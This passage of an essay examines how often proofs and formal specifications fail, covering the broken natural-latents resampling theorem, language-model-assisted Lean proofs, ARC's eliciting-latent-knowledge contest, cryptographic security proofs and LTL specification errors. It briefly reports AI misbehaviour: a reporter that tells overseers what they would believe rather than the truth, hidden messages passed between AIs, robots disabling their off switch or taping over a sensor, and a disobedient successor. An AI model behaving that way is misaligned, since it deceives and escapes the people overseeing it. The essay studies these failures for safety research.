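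If you know about the first alarm, the second adds nothing about Λ, so one error is zero. If you know only about the second, the first adds one bit on the nights when the second sounds. Those nights have probability 2b, so the larger error is 2b bits.

We now resample Λ from the second alarm, so Λ′ is "no" if that alarm is silent and is decided by a coin toss if it sounds. Someone who knows that the first alarm is silent is almost certain that Λ′ is "no", but learning that the second is sounding changes that to an even chance. Information-theoretic measures give such surprises a large weight. For small b, the new error is about (b/2) log₂(2e/b) − b bits, where e is about 2.718, and dividing by 2b gives the factor by which the error has grown.

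| Probability b | New error ÷ old error |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 7.6 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10.1 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 75 |

The ratio passes 9 somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth and has no upper limit, so the theorem would fail with any larger constant too. The theorem requires every combination of outcomes to be possible, but giving the missing combinations a far smaller probability hardly changes the figures. Wentworth and Lorell also found that the ratio has no upper limit when they strengthened the published counterexample, using probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰.

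Anyone who searches with ordinary probabilities will see ratios well below 9. Wentworth and Lorell's numerical search before publication suggested that the true limit was about 8, and they hoped to prove a limit of 4. They also saw some violations when nearly all the probability was on one outcome, but attributed them to numerical error. This was reasonable because standard computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so calculations with such small probabilities can easily give badly wrong results.

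Gillen and Harwood also suspected a numerical error when their own search turned up a violation. They had planned to try for the bounty, and when the published proof closed it, they decided to study the proof and tighten its bound. By the time they found the violation, they had worked through the argument and felt confident of every step. One of them recalled being "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spending a full day looking for the bug. They settled the matter only by switching to software that calculates with as many digits as needed, then switching again because the first replacement had a bug that sometimes dropped digits without warning. According to Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, finding the flaw took about 20 hours, and understanding and verifying it took several more days.

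One commenter had been suspicious of the faulty step, writing that the trick of shrinking the errors felt "like magic" while everything else made sense. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that the technique felt powerful and explained how they had come up with it.

### What the error cost

The August proof used the false theorem, so it failed too. Its authors had expected to base nearly all their later work on natural latents on the result, and had planned to rewrite an earlier paper around it. After a few days with the counterexample, they were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

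They were too pessimistic. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't use resampling, so it was unaffected. The bigger claim, that a good stochastic latent implies a good deterministic one, no longer had a proof but still looked true. Gillen and Harwood searched for counterexamples, and in the worst case they could find, the best deterministic latent had 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

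Lorell soon proved a version of the resampling theorem using a different measure of error, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (October 2025). The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, so it never exceeds one bit, however surprising an outcome is. Its square root is a true distance, so distances can be added up without approximation. If the original errors are ε₁, ε₂ and ε_med (for mediation), each error after resampling is at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med). In the alarm example, resampling lowers the error on this measure from about 0.62 to 0.56 bits.

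This time Lorell ran a search for counterexamples to the bound and found none. A reader had a language model write another search, which also found none, though the reader said they hadn't read the code. But Lorell wasn't sure that the new bound's symmetric measure was the right way to measure error. KL divergence has a clear meaning as the loss from using a wrong model, and commenters disagreed about whether symmetry made sense here. The repair fixed a proof error by changing the statement being proved, and the new statement might not be the one people needed.

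Gillen and Harwood spent part of the following months trying to prove the bigger claim with the original measure. They found three simple deterministic latents that are always available, and hoped to show that one of them is always nearly as good as the best stochastic latent. A commenter ruled this out with an example in which two strings of 2k random bits share their first k bits and are otherwise unrelated. The shared bits are a perfect natural latent, but each of the three simple latents has an error of k bits. Gillen and Harwood never found a proof of the bigger claim, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

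### A proof that nobody has to read

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell announced a proof written in Lean, which had checked every step. The proof followed about a month of work with several language models. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent.

This guarantee is weak. If the best stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the theorem ensures there is a deterministic one with an error of at most 1.771 bits. That bound is useless for two yes-or-no variables, because a latent that never changes has an error of at most one bit. Other people, also working with language models, reduced C to 698 and then to 96, which would lower the bound to 0.096 bits. Someone else proved that C can't be below 1.948.

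Lorell didn't write the proof out in prose, because it was too ugly to be worth reading, so readers who wanted to know whether to believe it had to examine the statement it proved. One worried that the AI had proved something other than what Lorell intended, which *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes as the one thing a proof assistant can't rule out. Another reader had written a formal statement of the same conjecture by hand before the announcement, and with a little connecting code, Lorell's proof also proved that version. This makes an error in the statement much less likely, though two people who formalise an idea separately could still make the same mistake.

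Lean also filtered out bad attempts. One researcher spent about two weeks prompting a language model to prove the conjecture and got a purported proof. He then asked the model to formalise the argument. Over another week it found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and he gave up.

Lean can't filter out correct proofs of the wrong theorem, and it accepted one when a commenter extended this result. He used GPT-5.6 to prove a bound for any number of observations instead of two, checked the formal definitions and was happy with them. Soon afterwards he noticed that his proof covered only "weak" natural latents, though he had meant to prove the bound for strong ones. A latent is weakly redundant if you can recover it from all the observations except any one of them, and strongly redundant if you can recover it from any single one. The bias of a die is weakly redundant over 1,000 rolls, since any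 999 of them give a good estimate, but one roll tells you very little. He found this specification error by rereading what he had proved, and later added the strong version.

### Reading, searching and building

In the resampling case, four people read the proof carefully and believed it. Once the counterexample showed that the proof was wrong, they reread it and quickly found the mistake.

Authors do better when they try to break their own results. The natural latents guarantee for Alice and Bob assumes that the two make exactly the same predictions, which no two real minds do. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped that nearly the same predictions would give nearly the same latents, but they found a counterexample, which they presented in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. The 2015 corrigibility report also published the faults of utility indifference alongside the proofs. But self-criticism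 depends on the author suspecting the right thing, which took Yudkowsky and Hutter years.

A computer search can catch errors that a confident reader misses, because it doesn't depend on its author's intuitions. But it can't detect a faulty proof of a true statement, so it would have found nothing wrong with the bigger claim of August 2025. It also tends to miss extreme cases. Gillen and Harwood ran tens of hours of automated searches and never found a ratio above about 1.82, but the later lower bound of 1.948 means that worse cases exist. Searching also requires a program that can detect a failure. Such a program is easy to write for an inequality between two errors and possible for a small model of a robot with an off switch, but nobody can write one that detects every outcome people would regret.

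Building something tests a theory against cases that its author didn't choose. Wentworth's approach in *The Plan* is to apply the mathematics to many ordinary physical systems and see whether it fits. An objective can be tested by training or programming an agent to follow it. Krakovna and colleagues learned this way that robots penalised only for lost options would disable their off switch. But a small simulated robot exposes only the faults it can exploit. Armstrong found his objection to attainable utility preservation by reasoning, and it requires an agent that can build and program a helper.

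### Prizes and contests

Paying strangers to look for mistakes should bring in people with different blind spots. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, ran the largest such attempt in this field in early 2022, on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. The AI may know that a thief has swapped the diamond for a photograph, even though the cameras still show a diamond. ARC wanted a training method that would make the AI report what it knows.

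Two very different reporters look the same in training. One reports the truth, while the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. Their answers match whenever the people grading them understand the situation. ARC's researchers treated the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible world where that method produces the wrong reporter. One such case, even an unlikely one, was enough to reject a proposal.

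ARC received 197 proposals and didn't regard any as a solution. It gave 32 of them prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Many entrants had similar ideas, so ARC could answer them in groups. For example, some proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI do its job. The breaker replied that the reporter could hide the useful information in the wording of misleading answers, where the second AI would find it and people wouldn't.

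If the entries had been independent, 197 failures would put the success rate below about 1.5%, by the rule of three. The entries overlapped, so the real limit is higher. Most entrants had also spent no more than a few weeks on the problem, and ARC was paying for promising ideas rather than finished solutions. The contest could reject proposals quickly but couldn't confirm that one worked, because a surviving proposal would have shown only that ARC's staff couldn't think of a case where it failed.

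Rewards also affect whether people look for errors. ARC paid people to propose solutions and did most of the work of looking for flaws itself. Public cryptographic competitions give entrants a reason to break each other's designs. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof, but once they had accepted their own proof, the bounty gave nobody a reason to look for errors in it. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw because they wanted practice with the proofs.

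Public criticism without a contest can work too, if the right people are interested. In 2019, Michael Cohen posted a design for an "unambitious" AI on LessWrong, and he, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter published it the following year as "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence". The AI works in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. It maximizes only its reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, so any power it gained over the outside world would come too late to increase that reward.

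This holds only if the AI understands its situation. It might wrongly believe that its reward depends on something outside the room, and a world model with this mistake could fit all its past experience. The design therefore favours models that need less computer memory. The proof that the AI eventually becomes unambitious assumes that a sufficiently accurate model with the mistake always needs more memory than the true one.

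Wei Dai and Paul Christiano were among those who gave feedback, and the published paper thanks both. Critics like these can question the memory assumption, the part that most needs questioning, without finding any fault in the algebra. But they can't settle it by argument alone, because it is a claim about every possible model that a very capable AI might consider, and nobody can list them all. Critics also choose what to read, so a design by a well-connected author gets free attention from some of the best people in the field, while other designs may get none.

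### Paying for outside review

A funder can get around this by choosing the reviewers. In 2016, while deciding on a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and outside academics to assess several of MIRI's recent papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that MIRI's research agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It summarised one discussion among its advisers by comparing the papers to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it thought its judgement might be wrong.

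The main conclusions were about the value of the work rather than mistakes in it. The other methods barely address this. A counterexample search can't show that a correct theorem is irrelevant, and people who volunteer to check a theory usually already think it matters. Reviewers who don't start with that belief are better placed to notice that a proof is about the wrong thing.

Paid reviewers may also lack the background to judge what the right thing is, and they don't always agree. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine-learning researcher it rated highly had written a very positive review of a newer MIRI paper on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. A few weeks of paid reading is also unlikely to uncover errors like the one in the resampling theorem, which was missed by readers who were working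 on nothing else.

### Research that stays private

Of these methods, only the author's own checking works on a theory that nobody else can see. In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, mainly because it feared that the results could speed up the development of dangerous AI. In late 2020, it reported that the main line of this work had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to focus on it.

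MIRI may well have been right to stop. But outsiders can't tell whether the ideas contained a fixable error, or whether a private result that MIRI still trusts contains an undiscovered one. Other researchers can't avoid the same dead ends, and any count of how often such theories succeed leaves out these failures.

Wentworth and Lorell believed their proof, had numerical results that seemed to support the theorem, and had an explanation for the few results that didn't. They were about to build the rest of their theory on the theorem. The flaw was found because the argument was public, so two people they hadn't asked could download it and try to improve it. The Lean proof gained much of its credibility from a stranger who had independently written down the same conjecture.

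## How often are proofs wrong in mathematics and cryptography?

Safety researchers have published too few theorems for anyone to say how often such theorems are wrong. Mathematicians and cryptographers have published far more, and cryptographers prove theorems about systems that people then rely on.

### Bad proofs and false theorems

A theorem may be true even if its published proof is wrong. In the natural latents work of August 2025, the resampling theorem was false, which left a bigger claim built on it without a valid proof, but that claim later turned out to be true. Whether the theorem is true matters for safety, because a false theorem about an AI could lead people to switch on something dangerous, while a true one holds even if nobody has a valid proof of it.

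Bad proofs of true theorems seem to be much more common than false theorems. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects examples of both, repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that summarises new papers. Boas thought that most new results were true but that their proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong".

The essay also retells a story by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota about David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century. German editors planning to publish Hilbert's collected papers found them full of errors and hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. Over three years, she corrected all but one paper without major changes to the theorems. The exception was a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets.

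The best-known wrong proof of a true theorem is Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. The hard case is a country whose five neighbours already use all four colours. Kempe freed a colour for it by swapping two colours along one chain of countries and a different pair along a second chain. Either swap alone keeps the colouring valid, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a map on which making both swaps gives two neighbouring countries the same colour. Nobody had a valid proof until 1976.

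False theorems can last even longer. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published what mathematicians took to be a solution to Hilbert's 21st problem, which asks whether certain differential equations exist. He still believed his solution was correct when he died in 1967, and Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989.

These examples don't establish an error rate. Boas's remark comes second-hand from Richard Hamming, and Rota's story is an anecdote about one man's papers. The Kempe and Plemelj cases are well documented, but people remember them because they are striking. The essay also reports two guesses at a general rate. An acquaintance of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport put it at about a third, while a mathematician friend of the researcher Anders Sandberg thought that about 1% of papers were seriously flawed. They may have had different kinds of error in mind. Both figures are far above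 Kornai's lower bound of one in a million.

Mathematicians' theorems may hold up even when their proofs are wrong, because the proof is rarely the only reason to believe a theorem. Its author has usually tried examples and knows how it fits with other results. Sandberg suspects that this kind of intuition works only in the area where someone developed it. Safety theorists work in a young field with few settled results, so they have less reason to trust their intuition when a proof fails. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition about the resampling theorem was wrong.

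### Counting errors by machine

In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used an automated system to check tens of thousands of mathematics papers. The system flagged errors in 3.6% of the papers on geometric topology, 11.4% of those on dynamical systems and 13.6% of those on the history of mathematics.

These figures are weak evidence. Rivin gives the total as over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the table of results adds up to about 49,000. Category theory has an error rate of 6.1% in the table and 0% in the discussion. More importantly, Rivin reports no expert check of how many flagged errors are real. The system flagged seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but for four of them it judged that its own analysis was wrong too. In one of the four, its analysis gives the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on as a sequence with unbounded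 gaps, although no gap is larger than 2.

A low false-alarm rate would be enough to produce most of these numbers. Suppose 2% of papers contain a serious error, and the system flags all of them, along with 8% of sound papers. It would then flag 2% + 0.08 × 98%, or about 10% of papers, five times the true error rate.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes using a language model to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. Human experts checked 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 83.2% of them. That figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the model missed, and the papers were about AI rather than pure mathematics, where errors may be harder to spot.

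Translating theorems into a formal language gives firmer results, because it makes vague or careless statements definite enough to test. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated by hand the main results of 50 papers that the journal, one of the top in mathematics, had published since 2020. They found slips in nine of the papers (18%). In seven of these, an AI audit found that the printed theorem is false because it leaves out an assumption. One theorem about random polynomials fails for degree 2, and another needs a set to be non-empty.

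Nearly all the repairs are trivial, and no expert reader would have been misled. But with a formal objective, no expert reader fills in what the author obviously meant. The sorting specification from *claimcheck*, which a program could satisfy by returning an empty list, failed in the kind of case that mathematicians leave out.

By 2 October 2026, 40 of the 50 corrected theorems had accepted formal proofs. So at least 80% of the 50 are true, assuming the formal versions match what the mathematicians meant. Nobody has shown any of the other ten to be false. This supports the view that false theorems are rare, at least in a journal with very careful referees. It doesn't show how many of the published proofs were right, because a formal proof can use a different argument. The sample is also skewed towards theorems that are easy to state in Lean.

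### How a security reduction works

Cryptographers prove something more like a safety theorem. They usually use a security reduction, which turns any way of breaking a scheme into a way of solving the hard problem it is based on. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide the work into four parts: describing the scheme, defining the attacker, stating the assumptions, and giving the proof. Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme is simple enough to illustrate all four.

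- *Scheme:* Alice chooses two large primes, p and q, keeps them secret, and publishes their product n. To send her a message m, Bob squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder, c. Alice can recover m because square roots of this kind are easy to find for anyone who knows p and q.
- *Attacker:* Eve sees n and c, and wants m.
- *Assumption:* Nobody can find the prime factors of n in a reasonable time.
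- *Proof:* If Eve has a method for finding these square roots, she can use it to factor n.

To see why the last claim is true, suppose Eve picks a random number r, squares it, and runs her method on the remainder after dividing by n. The method returns a number s whose square leaves the same remainder, so n divides s² − r² = (s − r)(s + r). There are normally four such numbers, and the method gets the same input whichever one Eve picked, so half the time s is neither r nor n − r. Then one of the two primes divides s − r and the other doesn't, and Eve can quickly find the prime that s − r shares with n.

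For example, let n = 77 and r = 10. The square of 10 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The four numbers below 77 whose squares leave that remainder are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the method returns 32, Eve calculates 32 − 10 = 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If it returns 10 or 67, she learns nothing and tries again with another r.

So breaking the scheme is at least as hard as factoring, and the proof is sound. But soon afterwards, Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker might trick Alice into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Eve could then use the reduction in the proof to factor n. She squares a random r and sends Alice the result. If Alice decrypts it and lets Eve see the answer, Alice has computed the square root that the proof imagined Eve finding herself, and half the time Eve can factor n and read everything. After ten tries, Eve's chance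 of success is about 99.9%.

The error was in the definition of the attacker, who in reality could do more than read messages, and not in the assumption that factoring is hard. Cryptographers now usually require encryption to withstand an attacker who can have other messages decrypted. Even that definition took a long time to settle. Koblitz and Menezes cite a 2009 paper that reports several discrepancies between versions of it that people had treated as the same.

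### What attackers could see

An attacker may also learn things that the model leaves out. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a widely used form of RSA encryption in which every message had to begin with two particular bytes. If a server decrypted a message and those bytes were missing, it sent back an error. An attacker who had intercepted an encrypted message could multiply the hidden message by a number of his choice without decrypting it, send the result to the server, and see whether he got an error. From each response he learned a little about the size of the number that represented the message, and after perhaps a million attempts he could read it.

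MIRI lists this as one way formal security requirements can fail. But the format Bleichenbacher attacked had no security proof, so his attack shows what a model might leave out rather than how a proved scheme fails.

In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that one of the encryption methods in TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, was secure, and he assured users that the versions then in use were safe. His model left out the padding, the filler that brings each message up to a fixed length. Two years later, other researchers used the padding to recover parts of messages. They sent altered messages to a server, and its response times showed whether it had rejected a message because of the padding or a later check.

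The designers of TLS changed the protocol in 2006 to make the two responses take nearly the same time. In 2011 another group proved the new version secure, provided that an attacker cannot tell why the server rejected a message, and warned that the proof might not apply otherwise. In 2013 two researchers measured the small remaining time difference and used it in another attack. The 2018 version of TLS dropped this encryption method.

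In other cases, the proof describes a different system from the one people use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other the x and y coordinates of a point on a curve. Both devices then display a six-digit code calculated from the points, and their owner checks that the codes match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this procedure is secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that someone between the devices could change both y coordinates to zero. The codes still matched, because real devices calculate them from the x coordinates alone. A quarter of the time, the two devices then agreed on a key of zero, which the attacker knew.

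Lindell's proof models each point as a single object, with the code calculated from the whole point. Bluetooth as he modelled it would have detected the attack, but nobody was using that version. This is an implementation error, although the engineers had correctly followed their own standard and Lindell had simplified it.

### Errors in the proofs themselves

MIRI refers to the 2007 signature scheme with the faulty four-page proof as OMS, but Koblitz and Menezes describe the one that failed as a sequential aggregate signature scheme, which lets several people sign in turn and combines their signatures into one. Its security depended on a new mathematical problem, and the designers offered a proof that the problem was hard. In 2009, Hwang and colleagues found an error in that hardness proof, which is an unusual place for one, and the problem turned out to be easy. A reduction can only transfer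 difficulty from one problem to another, so it gives no assurance of security if the original problem is easy.

OCB2 is a method of encrypting a message while also detecting tampering. Its designer published it with a security proof in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009. In 2018, cryptographers found practical attacks that the proof was supposed to rule out.

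Such delays are normal. Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed proofs for important schemes, most of them from the field's top conferences. The median time between the paper that claimed the proof and the paper that exposed the error is about seven and a half years. They blame publishing habits for much of this. Conferences have strict deadlines, long proofs go into appendices that reviewers are not expected to read, and finding others' mistakes earns less credit than writing a new paper. In 2018, cryptographers posted 1,251 papers to their main online archive, about 24 a week.

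False claims may also be more common among cryptographers' faulty proofs than among mathematicians'. Koblitz and Menezes describe how ten of the errors found by Mridul Nandi, a prolific critic of such proofs, turned out:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Somebody repaired or replaced the proof | 4 |
| The proof survived with a weaker guarantee or a stronger assumption | 2 |
| The claimed level of security was wrong | 2 |
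| The scheme was completely insecure | 2 |

Four of the ten claims were false, whereas Taussky-Todd found only one of Hilbert's theorems beyond repair. Ten cases from one critic are too few to estimate an error rate, and people are more likely to notice an error that leads to an attack. But the pattern fits Wei Dai's argument that people attempt more proofs of false statements when they can't first rule those statements out by testing.

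Neither this table nor the list of ten shows how likely a new proof is to be wrong, because nobody counted the correct proofs.

### How many designs fail

Public competitions come closer to giving a failure rate, since organisers publish every entry. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted 69 designs for encryption and digital signatures that were meant to withstand quantum computers. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many were broken. He called a design broken if its smallest proposed version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher whose security NIST had set as the minimum. If the evidence was unclear, he counted the design as safe.

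| Date | Designs known to have failed |
|---|---|
| End of 2017, within days or weeks | 8 of 69 (12%) |
| End of the first round, January 2019 | 20 of 69 (29%) |
| November 2023 | 48% of the 69 |

The figure for 2017 comes from *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020), which counted designs that had been attacked. That may be a looser standard. The figure for 2023 comes from a post by Bernstein (2023) summarising his results. The rate was similar in the earlier competition that chose AES. Bernstein cites an estimate, based on its 15 entries, that a new cipher had about a one in three chance of being publicly broken within a year.

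The designs still unbroken after the first round are a better guide to how useful a year of public attack is. By November 2023, attackers had broken 25% of them, compared with 36% of the designs that NIST's experts selected for the second round. The experts therefore did worse than if they had kept every unbroken design. This may not mean that they chose badly, because attackers concentrate on designs that might become standards. NIST also cared about speed and size, which gives designers a reason to leave less margin for error.

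Some designs were broken late in NIST's selection process, after they had been open to public attack for more than four years. Rainbow, a signature scheme, was a third-round finalist when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that he could recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. In July 2022, NIST chose SIKE, an encryption scheme, for further study in a fourth round. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

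These are failure rates for designs, and a broken design doesn't always mean a faulty proof. The attack on SIKE solved the mathematical problem its designers had assumed to be hard, so the error was in the assumption. Related assumptions can fail together. Koblitz and Menezes describe four variants of one hardness assumption that researchers proposed for multilinear maps, a new type of mathematical tool from 2013. Other researchers showed that all four were false.

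Bernstein's definition also makes some failures look worse than they were. A design counts as broken if its smallest version falls slightly short of NIST's target, even if a larger version would still be safe. But the 48% includes only published attacks, so the true rate could be much higher.

NIST is still looking for more signature schemes. It announced the candidates in July 2023 and kept 14 of them for the second round, which began in October 2024, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page on the contest. In May 2026, NIST cut the list to nine and allotted about two years for the next round (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). These cuts don't show how many schemes were broken, because NIST also drops designs that are too slow or too large.

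NIST seems to have become more cautious. Four of the nine candidates belong to the same family as Rainbow, and NIST is unlikely to approve any of them without a further round. It also wants to better understand the assumptions behind two others, HAWK and SQIsign, which it considers relatively new. SQIsign uses the same branch of mathematics as SIKE, but the attack on SIKE relied on extra information that SQIsign doesn't publish.

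### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised security proofs since 2004. They object partly to the word "proof", because it suggests complete certainty and something only specialists need to read. They prefer "argument", which suggests something any well-educated person might question. They fear that a claimed proof discourages people from looking for attacks, since trying to break a scheme already proved secure seems a waste of time.

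They also argue that a correct proof can guarantee very little security. A reduction might show only that breaking a scheme takes at least 1/2⁴⁰ (about one trillionth) of the work needed to solve the hard problem the scheme is based on. If that problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the theorem guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, which ordinary computers can perform.

Experts can misjudge such guarantees. In 2006 Mihir Bellare, one of the founders of the field, published a proof about NMAC, a method for checking who sent a message. He concluded that one version was safe for up to about 2⁴⁴ (18 trillion) uses. His proof relied on an algorithm that exists mathematically but that nobody could find in practice, so he had to assume that no algorithm of this kind could break the underlying component. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that some can, which reduces the guarantee to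 at most 2²² (about four million) uses. The theorem no longer gave much reason to trust NMAC, though this didn't show that NMAC was insecure.

Trying to prove a scheme secure can even make it worse. Many security proofs treat a scheme's hash function as if its outputs were perfectly random. Some designers consider this assumption a weakness and change their schemes so that the proof doesn't need it. One such change to RSA signatures made it easy for an attacker to create his own key that fits someone else's signature. If lottery players signed their numbers, he could use such a key to claim the winner's ticket. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent don't have this problem.

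Koblitz and Menezes still think proofs are useful. Writing a proof forces designers to be precise, and the proof rules out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. If designers get stuck proving a scheme secure, the obstacle sometimes points to a real weakness.

The cryptographer Ivan Damgård defended security reductions in 2007, arguing that a reduction would have excluded attacks like Bleichenbacher's. In his experience, design errors usually allow attacks that bypass the hard problem instead of solving it, and a reduction is meant to rule those out. He concluded that the only reasonable approach is to aim to design systems for which reductions can be given.

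OAEP, the scheme that replaced the format Bleichenbacher attacked, is a good test of this view. It came with a security proof from 1994. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof, which cryptographers repaired for RSA, the case that mattered most in practice. But the same year, James Manger showed that an attacker can still read messages encrypted with OAEP if a server's error messages or response times reveal why it rejected a message. Damgård was right that the reduction excluded Bleichenbacher's attack as the model described it, but a similar attack still worked when servers leaked information that the model left out.

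Bernstein criticizes both sides. He points out that the claim about what "usually" goes wrong rests on a few examples, and that a rule requiring reductions has to specify which ones count, since a designer can always prove that a scheme is as secure as itself. He also notes that Koblitz and Menezes list many failures of "provably secure" schemes without saying how many such schemes exist or how often other schemes fail.

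To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the failure rates of similar schemes with and without reductions. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than either side's. It is better to have a sound reduction, because it rules out the attacks its model covers, but designers still need people to try to break the scheme.

### Is cryptography a fair comparison?

Whether cryptographers' error rates carry over to AI objectives depends on how similar the two problems are.

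In most respects, cryptographers have an easier job than people specifying AI objectives, because their goals are narrow. A typical definition of secure encryption requires that an attacker who knows a message is one of two possibilities can't identify it noticeably better than by guessing. This fits in a few lines, yet cryptographers spent decades discovering what attackers might see or do. A formal statement of what an AI should value would have to cover much more. A rule about shutdown is closer in size to a definition of secure encryption, though the five requirements from 2015 omitted the need to keep people informed.

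Cryptographers also get better feedback than people who write AI objectives. Someone who finds a weakness in a signature scheme can forge a signature on a laptop, which harms nobody and convinces others within minutes. The NIST contests attracted many skilled attackers, who could build their reputations by breaking a rival's design. Critics of AI objectives usually have to describe an imaginary AI and argue about what it would do, because nobody can safely test an objective on a very capable AI to settle the question. A few people found most of the faults in the 15 proposals counted earlier.

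Experienced cryptographers still make errors, although experience ought to help them too. Bellare and Phillip Rogaway did much to establish the modern style of security proof, and between them they worked on four of the ten flawed proofs that Koblitz and Menezes list. Safety researchers have had much less practice at writing formal definitions and seeing them fail.

The main reason to think that cryptography might be harder is that people try to break it. Koblitz and Menezes describe the field as unusual in applied mathematics because it deals with "malicious human opponents who are clever, devious, and powerful". Nobody searches for the load that a bridge's engineer forgot, and an AI with a correct objective has no reason to look for holes in it. So a small gap that would break a cipher might do no harm in an AI's objective.

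This reassurance is weakest when people most need it, because an AI that maximises a wrong objective will search for whatever scores highest, including things its makers never considered. The cleaning robot that tapes over its sensor finds the flaw just as an attacker would, even though it isn't hostile. The harder and more widely an AI searches, the more closely it resembles an attacker. A system that mostly imitates familiar human behaviour might never find a gap that a powerful maximiser would exploit at once.

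Cryptographers may also fail more often because they compete on speed. Bernstein counted the smallest version of each design, which has the narrowest margin for error. Safety researchers could accept a slower or less useful AI for a wider margin, if their employers allowed it. But a wider margin helps only with errors of degree. A longer key protects against an attack that is somewhat faster than expected, whereas no number in utility indifference could be increased to stop the agent from building a disobedient successor.

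Eight of the 15 AI proposals (53%) have known fatal faults, close to the 48% of NIST's entries that had failed by 2023. The match is probably a coincidence, because NIST's entrants were submitting designs for worldwide use, while many of the AI proposals were exploratory. A more informative figure is that 25% of the NIST designs that survived a year of expert attack failed within the next five years. The other seven AI proposals have not faced comparable scrutiny, so their survival so far is much weaker evidence that they are sound.

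## How often do people write specifications that say what they mean?

The failure rates in cryptography mix specification errors with every other kind of error. Experimenters can measure specification errors separately by giving people a simple requirement in English and checking whether the formula they write matches it. They can also show people a formula and ask what it allows.

### Writing a rule for a light

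Several of these experiments use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for what must hold over time. Engineers use it to verify hardware and software, and roboticists use it to plan what robots do. LTL treats time as an endless sequence of states and adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

- *always(x)*: x holds now and in every later state.
- *eventually(x)*: x holds now or in some later state.
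- *after(x)*: x holds in the next state.
- *x until y*: y holds sooner or later, and x holds in every state before that.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misunderstand LTL. They got the idea when two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL in a talk and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They asked students and researchers to formalise requirements about a panel of coloured lights. One requirement was that the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A common answer was

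eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))

This requires a moment when the light is on and after which it stays off. It doesn't restrict what happened before that moment.

| Red light over time | Meets the requirement? | Satisfies the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| off, on, off, off, off … | Yes | Yes |
| on, off, on, off, off … | No | Yes |
| on, on, on, off, off … | No | Yes |

People who write this formula seem to imagine that "eventually" picks out the first time the light is on. In fact any time will do, including the last. A correct version is

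(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))

Seventeen people made the mistake, including two researchers in formal methods, the study of mathematical specification and proof for computer systems. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

Four students gave a different wrong answer:

((not Red) until Red) and eventually(Red ⇒ after(always(not Red)))

The arrow means "if … then". Greenman and colleagues specialize in how people misread LTL, but in a peer-reviewed paper on the subject they misread the second half of this one-line formula. They said it requires the light to go off for good after some state in which it is on. An "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so any state with the light off satisfies the second half. The formula therefore allows a light that starts off, comes on and stays on forever.

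Both groups found it harder to write formulas than to describe them in English:

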